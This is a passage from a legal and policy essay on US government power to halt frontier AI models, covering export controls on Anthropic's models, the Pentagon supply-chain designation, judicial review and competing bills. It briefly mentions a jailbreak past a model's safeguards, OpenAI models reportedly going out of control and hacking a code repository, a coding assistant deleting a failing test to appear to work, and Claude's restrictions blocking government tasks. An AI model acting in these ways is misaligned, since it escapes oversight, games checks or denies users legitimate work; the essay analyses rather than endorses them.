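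It is disputed whether a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control, and the legal case differs for each.

| What the government controls | Foreigners affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Employees who handle them, and anyone who is sent a copy | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
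| Dangerous outputs, such as code for an attack | Users who receive them | Arguable, if an output is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every user | Weak, because BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

The June letter covered all use. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI, since a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because such access reveals nothing.

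The government's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This comparison works as long as distillation is also laborious, but the government's argument is stronger if distillation has become quick and cheap.

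In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Courts give such evidence little weight, because Congress may also pass a law to settle a dispute about what an older one means.

The Harvard essay identifies another possible defence in a rule that exempts widely disseminated software. This is hard to reconcile with the first defence, because if Fable's users never receive the model, Anthropic can hardly have disseminated it to them.

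### What a court could have reviewed

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. But Congress exempted officials' actions under the export statute from the Act's rules on public consultation and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions (text on govinfo). So a judge could not ordinarily have reviewed whether the evidence about the jailbreak justified the June order.

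Courts can still stop officials who act *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers, but this form of review is much weaker. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the delivery company FedEx objected that BIS could penalise it for carrying illegal exports even if it did not know they were illegal. The D.C. Circuit called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. It ruled against FedEx because the company had not shown that the department plainly broke a clear and specific command in the statute.

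Eleven days later, a Chinese company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang also lost, in the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had barred it from receiving American exports over alleged forced labour. The court gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. It also doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it merely breaks its own regulations. That doubt would have hurt a challenge to the Anthropic order, since the best arguments that remote use is not an export come from BIS's own rules and advice.

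A procedural claim might have done better. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) asks whether the department followed the statute's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). If the process does apply to interim controls, Commerce skipped an express requirement of the statute. Even then, it could have relied on its second ground, the risk of diversion to military intelligence.

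The export statute also leaves constitutional claims open, as Dong (2026) notes in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, which discusses a dispute over fees for chip licences. Anthropic or its users could therefore have argued that the order restricted speech, but they would first have had to persuade a judge that the First Amendment protects a model's answers. If they had, the government would have struggled to defend the order, because Lutnick's letter lacked the safeguards required by *Freedman v. Maryland*. The letter set no deadline and left Anthropic to apply for a licence.

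### The order under a proportionality test

The steps of a proportionality test are a good way to judge what was defensible in the June order, although an American court would not have used that test.

The order's aim is the easiest part to defend, because keeping a powerful hacking tool away from hostile intelligence services is legitimate by any standard. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern a factual basis. The order was probably also a suitable means of achieving that aim. A foreign agent could have evaded it by borrowing an American's account, but a measure is suitable if it helps achieve its aim, even imperfectly.

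Necessity is harder. The risk that Commerce cited concerned military intelligence in a few countries, and the order covered foreigners from all of them. It cut off Canadian programmers and the British government's AI Security Institute, which was in the middle of testing the models. It also barred some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The department had several milder options:

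- It could have limited the order to the countries named in the regulation it cited.
- It could have exempted Anthropic's staff and known security organisations from the start, as it did two weeks later for Mythos.
- It could have given Anthropic a few days to repair the filter or find a way to check nationality.
- It could have published technical thresholds for a new category of controlled item, so that the same rule applied to every developer.

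None of these would have removed the risk as quickly as a total block. The order might therefore survive for its first few days under the strict German version of the test, which counts an alternative only if it works equally well. It is much harder to defend for the period after Anthropic had a filter that stopped the technique. If officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, as Sacks said, they had tried a gentler measure. *Politico* also reported that the administration had asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

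The balancing step depends partly on whether a court would attribute the worldwide shutdown to the government. Formally, Americans could have kept using both models. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. But the order applied immediately and carried criminal penalties, and a company that cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones can safely comply only by cutting off everyone. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court considered the practical effect of a law that formally offered a choice.

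Anthropic said the order affected hundreds of millions of people. Some European lawmakers called America's ability to cut Europe off a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. But the order lasted 18 days and the government could reverse it, unlike a cyberattack on a power grid. If the jailbreak had exposed Mythos's full abilities, the suspension would have done little harm compared with the attacks it might have prevented. Anthropic said the order prevented almost nothing, because attackers could do the same things with other models that were still on sale. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* notes that this led some people to suspect the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk.

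The order was weakest on procedure. Urgency can excuse a lack of formal notice, and if officials had already raised the problem, the letter was less of a surprise than it looked. But urgency does not explain why the letter gave no reasons and had no end date. The department could have sent Anthropic a classified or confidential summary of its reasons. A letter that expired after 14 days would have protected the public just as well at first, and officials would have had to justify a renewal with whatever they had learned by then. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

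### A customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond the export statute.

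Legion was well placed to show that the order had injured it, because the letter directly barred its Canadian staff. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, had shut out Legion's American staff, but it could not have argued this about the Canadians.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case in July without a ruling. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). Courts sometimes let a case continue if the government could easily repeat what it did, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to do so. But a company that has regained access to its tools has little reason to pay to litigate that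 point. Commerce's claim that it can license remote use of a model therefore remains untested in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing in practice

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was limiting the launch "at their request". It had also told officials which partners would take part. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July, *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

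The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned voluntary review into licensing. It contends that OpenAI could not treat the next request as optional after watching the government switch off a competitor's product. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot see what standard a model has to meet. The think tank describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

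Lutnick's words partly support the claim. After the controls ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted by GovCon Wire. HSF Kramer also thinks the real question for the industry is how voluntary the review is after what happened to Anthropic.

The administration can answer that the executive order does not forbid anyone to release a model. The June letter did not contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models and the order did not change Commerce's export powers. No law required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. The model's limited preview lasted less than two weeks. A company might also welcome a government check on a model that could help attackers, and prefer a short delay to withdrawing the model after release.

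A licensing system requires permission and punishes those who go ahead without it. The government had not shown that it could do either for a model sold only to Americans. But every leading developer has foreign customers and staff, and Commerce had asserted that it could make a company seek a licence to serve them or face prosecution. Regulatory power of that kind counts towards coercion under *Vullo*. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of developers' position that summer, though the evidence that OpenAI gave way out of fear is circumstantial. Developers had to satisfy officials before a broad release, without the published standard, deadline and right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally provide.

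## How courts review a claim of danger

Legion dropped its lawsuit before any judge had to decide whether the government's fear of Fable was reasonable. When such a case goes ahead, the judge must decide whether the claimant may sue yet, what evidence to consider, how far to trust the officials' judgment, and what to order if they were wrong. The government can win on several of these points without proving that the technology is dangerous.

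### Who may sue, and when

A claimant in a US federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company that loses a licence can easily show this. People who think the government has been too lax have more trouble, because their injury is only a risk. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A government expert estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime skin cancer risk of about one in 200,000. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as an injury because two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably fall ill. A year later, in a case about car tyres, the same court doubted that small risks should count and asked for a substantial probability of harm.

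A catastrophic risk can easily exceed the figure in the pesticide case. Suppose a virus has a one in 10,000 chance, over a person's lifetime, of escaping from a laboratory and killing a tenth of the population. Each person's risk of dying is one in 100,000, twice the risk the court accepted. But in the pesticide case, the government's own expert supplied the number. Someone who sued over a lax AI licence would have to rely on a disputed estimate, which a judge could dismiss as speculation. Companies that want fewer restrictions therefore get into court more easily than people who want stricter ones.

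Courts also wait to review an agency's decision until it is final and has legal consequences. This keeps judges out of unfinished debates, but officials can cause a lot of harm with threats and informal requests that never lead to a final decision.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

American judges usually base their review of an agency's decision on the administrative record, the material officials had when they decided. They set the decision aside if it was "arbitrary and capricious", for example because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

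*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) is the leading case on applying this test to uncertain science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release no radiation once sealed in a permanent repository, though no such repository existed. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Justice O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had deliberately overstated other releases in the same set of estimates. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so nobody has tested the prediction.

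The commission in *Baltimore Gas* had found a danger negligible. Courts would defer in the same way to an agency that found a danger serious, so the rule mostly favours whoever controls the agency. It applies to scientific predictions within the agency's expertise. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court may defer heavily to an agency's judgment about whether a model is dangerous but not to its view of whether the law covers that kind of danger.

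In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic. It also declined to redo the science, but it set out the work officials must do before taking precautions. Denmark had banned the drug, a growth promoter called virginiamycin, in 1998 because it feared resistant bacteria. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the EU's member governments withdrew the drug's authorisation.

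In *Pfizer*, the court divided risk assessment into two parts. Scientists assess how likely and how serious the harm is, and politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. The scientific part must draw on the best advice available, from independent experts who work openly. Officials may reject their advisers' conclusion, but their reasons must meet the same scientific standard as the advice. The EU governments passed this test because they had relied on parts of the advisory committee's own analysis and on reports by other expert bodies. A court that applied *Pfizer* to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would first have asked to see the risk assessment.

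*Pfizer* suits catastrophic risk better than *Baltimore Gas* because it lets a government act before the science is settled and still gives judges something to check. The check is only modest, because an agency can write a long, careful document to support a decision it has already made.

### The right to see the evidence and answer it

The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law". *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) is the case courts use to decide how much process somebody must get, and when. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a paper review, without a hearing. Courts weigh:

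- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the procedure leads to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the Supreme Court thought that medical reports were fairly reliable and that he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments.

Urgency can justify a government acting before it holds a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy rotten poultry, leaving the owner to sue afterwards. In *Al Haramain*, the Ninth Circuit let the Treasury freeze the money of the Oregon branch of a Saudi charity without warning, because a group that expects a freeze can move its money. But it held that the Treasury should have explained its reasons after the freeze.

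Without such urgency, companies accused of endangering national security usually have a right to respond beforehand. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned American company to sell wind farm sites it had bought near a US Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. In August 2026 the court applied a similar rule in *Hesai*, a case about a firm that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". It held that the firm was entitled to due process because the label both damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts.

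A challenger who wins on this point may gain little. The D.C. Circuit told the Pentagon to reconsider Hesai's designation but left it in force in the meantime. In *Al Haramain*, the court decided that better notice would not have changed the result, so the charity stayed on the list.

### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms on 26 February 2026, two days after Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that allow it to exclude suppliers whose products might let somebody sabotage its computer systems.

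Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in California. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for the company on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. In a four-page memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an occasion when someone at Anthropic had questioned how the military was using Claude. The government's lawyers said that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. They also said that judges should defer to the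 department's predictions within its expertise, an argument that echoes *Baltimore Gas*.

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. A model does not change once the military has installed it, and the company cannot see, alter or switch off the installed copy. The military and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The company had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

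To assess retaliation, Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism had substantially motivated the measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet the department had accepted the same limits on Claude for two years and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

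The judge also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Michael's main fear rested on a mistake about how the technology works, which the company could have corrected in a letter. The second *Mathews* factor concerns this kind of error. The government could not use secrecy as a reason for not hearing from the company, because it later filed its whole record in public, and it showed no urgency.

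The record contained little support for the designation. The department prepared Michael's memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who did not write one. Hegseth had to find that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of any. In court, the government changed its main concern from a shutdown during an operation to a secretly "poisoned" future model. Lin concluded that the designation failed even under the most deferential review, because the department had stated no basis for suspecting sabotage.

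The government asked the judge to return the designation to the department for correction without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's. She refused, partly because her earlier order had been in force for five months and the government had shown no resulting harm. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

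### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

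At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed sceptical of the company's case. Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The panel split the same way on 25 September, when it upheld the exclusion two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

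| Issue | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm, under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Claude's restrictions | Open contract terms, which are not sabotage | A reason to doubt that Claude would work as needed |
| Notice | Due beforehand, since nothing was urgent | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
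| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The two statutes differ, but the courts also disagreed about what the facts meant. The Washington majority stressed that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin discussed such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of danger the statute covers (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

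The majority's worry about reliability is reasonable, because an army should not depend on software that may refuse an order, and judges are badly placed to say how much unreliability is tolerable in a war. But that worry mainly supports buying different software, which both sides agreed the department could do. Whether openly disclosed restrictions count as manipulating a system is a question about the statute, where deference to the department should matter much less. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The department's claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with its plan to keep using Claude for up to six months.

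Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. For now, the department may exclude Claude under the second statute, but the wider measures remain blocked.

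In these cases, the government was deciding what to buy and whom its contractors could use for its work, and Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public. Governments have more freedom as customers than as regulators, so the September ruling gives little support to an agency that wants to ban a model altogether. Hegseth's announcement went further by trying to cut Anthropic off from companies' private business, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. Lin's reasoning on notice and evidence would apply at least as strongly to a ban.

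### Evidence that one side cannot see

The Anthropic record was public, but evidence about a dangerous technology will often be secret. Officials may have learned about a weapon from a spy, or the evidence may explain how to build it. The simplest solution is a closed hearing, in which only the judge and the government see the material. This is fast and keeps the secret, but it leaves nobody to point out the government's mistakes. In the TikTok case, the government offered classified evidence, but the Supreme Court decided without it, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was glad the Court had done so.

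In *Al Haramain*, the court suggested two ways to make the use of secret evidence fairer. The government can write an unclassified summary, or it can show the material to a security-cleared lawyer for the other side. Cleared lawyers have represented Guantánamo detainees since the 2000s, under orders not to reveal the secrets to their clients.

Britain and Canada use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the interests of a party excluded from closed hearings. In Britain, once they have seen the secret material, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that party. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that the government must still tell a terrorism suspect enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

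Special advocates have made some difference. Canada introduced them in 2008, after its Supreme Court ruled that the previous system of closed hearings was unfair. In December 2009, after a hearing in which special advocates took part, a federal judge quashed the security certificate against Hassan Almrei, a Syrian whom Canada first detained in 2001. The judge found that much of the intelligence was out of date and that officials had not been candid with the court. But one success is weak evidence about the whole system, and nobody outside a closed hearing can measure how often an advocate misses something. Most of Britain's special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed procedures were inherently unfair. One of their complaints was that in practice they could not call their own witnesses.

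The lack of witnesses would be a serious weakness in a dispute about technology, where a lawyer may not know which questions to ask. But technical claims are easier to check than most intelligence, because someone else can often repeat the test. If officials say that a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, a cleared expert can try it on that model and on weaker ones. The results would give a judge more information than a cross-examination about whether to trust an informant.

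American judges can appoint their own experts but seldom do. In a 1993 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts, about four in five trial judges said they had never appointed one. One of the best-known panels, made up of four scientists, took about two years to report that the evidence did not show that silicone breast implants cause disease. Judges can also consult a technical adviser privately, which is quicker, but the parties may never hear the advice and so may have no chance to correct it.

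Sweden's land and environment courts include judges with technical or scientific training. In January 2018, one of these courts advised the government not to approve a permanent store for nuclear waste without more evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. The radiation safety authority had been satisfied with the design. The government asked for more information and approved the store in 2022. The case suggests that a court with its own scientists is more willing to question a regulator's experts, though it does not show whether the court or the regulator was right about the copper.

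### Whether review is too slow

Courts can take a long time to reach a full judgment, but they usually rule much sooner on interim relief, which decides what happens while the case continues. These early rulings address an objection officials often raise, that a catastrophe could happen before a lawsuit ends.

| Case | Ruling on interim relief | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | Same day | 15 days |
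| Anthropic, California | 17 days | 171 days |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 30 days | 200 days |
| *Pfizer Animal Health* | About 5 months | Over 3½ years |

A restriction normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it, so a slow judgment does not by itself delay protection. The EU court refused to suspend the antibiotic ban, so Pfizer could not sell the drug for that use while it waited for a judgment. Delay usually hurts the company. The government's objection is strongest when a judge suspends a restriction and turns out to be wrong. In Lin's case, the mistake would have been fairly easy to correct because the department remained free to stop using Claude, but a judge who let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights could not get them back.

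Fast procedures can address much of the concern that court review would delay urgent action, so urgency is a stronger reason to hold review quickly than to deny it. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before a full hearing but held that it had to offer a prompt one afterwards. An agency that stops the release of an AI model could similarly keep its order in force for a few days while a judge examines the evidence.

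Courts are more likely to make mistakes when they rule quickly. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case about a month after accepting it, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that he could not be as certain as he would have liked. A judge who has to review a new technology that quickly will tend to accept the government's account. If the early ruling only keeps a restriction in place for a short time, the judge can correct it after hearing from experts. Treating a hurried ruling as final is more dangerous, especially when the government's evidence was secret.

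## Drafting a lasting power with limits built in

In its 2026 disputes with Anthropic, the US government relied on statutes about exports and military purchasing, which Congress had not written to control dangerous AI models. A law written for that purpose could settle in advance who may stop a technology, on what evidence and for how long. Its drafters have to decide:

- which technologies and owners the law covers;
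- what event or finding lets officials act;
- how strong their evidence must be;
- whether an agency or a judge makes the decision;
- whether a court rules before an order takes effect or afterwards;
- how long the order lasts;
- what the state owes if the order was a mistake.

The drafting choices depend on one another. If a law lets an agency act immediately, a short time limit can reduce the harm from the agency's mistakes. A law that requires strong evidence must also let officials collect it.

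### Five proposals before Congress

Five detailed proposals were circulating in Washington by early December 2026, and Congress had passed none of them. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a sponsor. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also in July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major code repository. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down such models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

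The three House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft of the act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both appeared in early December.

Anthropic gave its own confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. The 37-page draft never mentions the company and leaves penalties and some time limits blank, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. But a spokesperson confirmed that it was Anthropic's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

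| Proposal | Models covered | Who assesses them | How the government can stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (July text) | Licensed independent organisations | It can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
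| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models, including those that only the developer uses | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halting order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developed with over $100 million of computing power, by a company earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | Nobody in advance; companies report incidents within 15 days | The Homeland Security Secretary can order a shutdown after an incident |
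| Anthropic's draft | Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with a separate $500 million revenue test | Independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Commerce asks a federal court to suspend the model |

### What to cover and who should check it

Computing power, cost and revenue are convenient criteria for identifying powerful models, because officials can check them without testing the models, and thresholds based on them exempt most universities and small firms. But they are only a rough guide to danger. As worded, the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue, or a model that its developer uses only internally. Anthropic's draft, which safety advocates consider weak, would cover more models by computing power than the FRONTIER Act, because its threshold is a tenth of the one in Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*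 (2026).

Any fixed technical threshold will become outdated. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Department to update the Act's definitions every year, which keeps the law current but also lets the department widen its own power. By contrast, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic's draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could make the rules stricter. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency change technical thresholds but leave the list of dangers and the conditions for a shutdown to Congress.

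Independent evaluators can keep technical findings somewhat independent of a department that a politician runs. But under Anthropic's draft they need no licence, and developers may pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The SAFE AI Act avoids this competition by using government staff, who also learn about a model before its release, but this gives the executive more power and more of the companies' secrets. Licensed evaluators whom the agency assigns and the companies pay for would reduce both the incentive for lenient audits and the concentration of power and secrets in the executive.

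### The trigger and the proof

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government may act only after a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Requiring an actual event guards against invented dangers, but it also means that if testers found a model could design a pandemic virus, the government would have to wait for an incident before acting. The definition also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Read literally, this covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work. Officials could therefore act over something trivial, though the bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident.

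Under Anthropic's draft, the government would instead have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a model will cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft's threshold comes from California law, where similar figures determine which risks a developer must assess and report. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines catastrophic risk with nearly the same casualty figure but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Requiring an *imminent* risk is much stricter. If a developer is days from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, officials may have only those days to prevent deaths that could be a year away. A drafter could allow officials to act when the last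 chance to prevent the deaths is about to pass.

The court would decide every question in the Anthropic case "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That would be easy to add. The lack of deference is a more serious disagreement, because under *Baltimore Gas* courts normally defer to agencies most when the science is uncertain. Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but accepts that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

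The MONITOR Act needs no trigger because it bars developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would at least give developers a process they could read and challenge. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* thinks pre-approval would slow deployment, keep out new competitors and concentrate power in regulators. All three effects are likely to some degree, so requiring approval is easiest to defend for the few models whose release nobody could reverse.

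Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It would also let officials limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, and require human oversight of AI research. They mainly object that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately. This delay also has a constitutional drawback, because the Commerce Secretary could meanwhile halt models without many of the rules that would later guide the decision.

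### Amodei's call for a protected blocking power

In June 2026, days before the Commerce Department's export order, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote an essay calling for a federal power to "block or deter deployment" of frontier models if an outside assessment found their risks unacceptable. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein recounts. The company's framework covered large developers and four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026).

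Anthropic had its own reasons to want such protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public. But every developer faces the danger Amodei described. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people before allowing its release. It accepts a temporary power to restrict models, but wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

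Amodei's two aims are in tension. The leaked draft does much more to protect developers from arbitrary officials, by requiring a demanding trigger and a prior court ruling, than to ensure that anyone will find a dangerous model or be able to stop it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

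### Court first or agency first

The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft give opposite answers on when a court should act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
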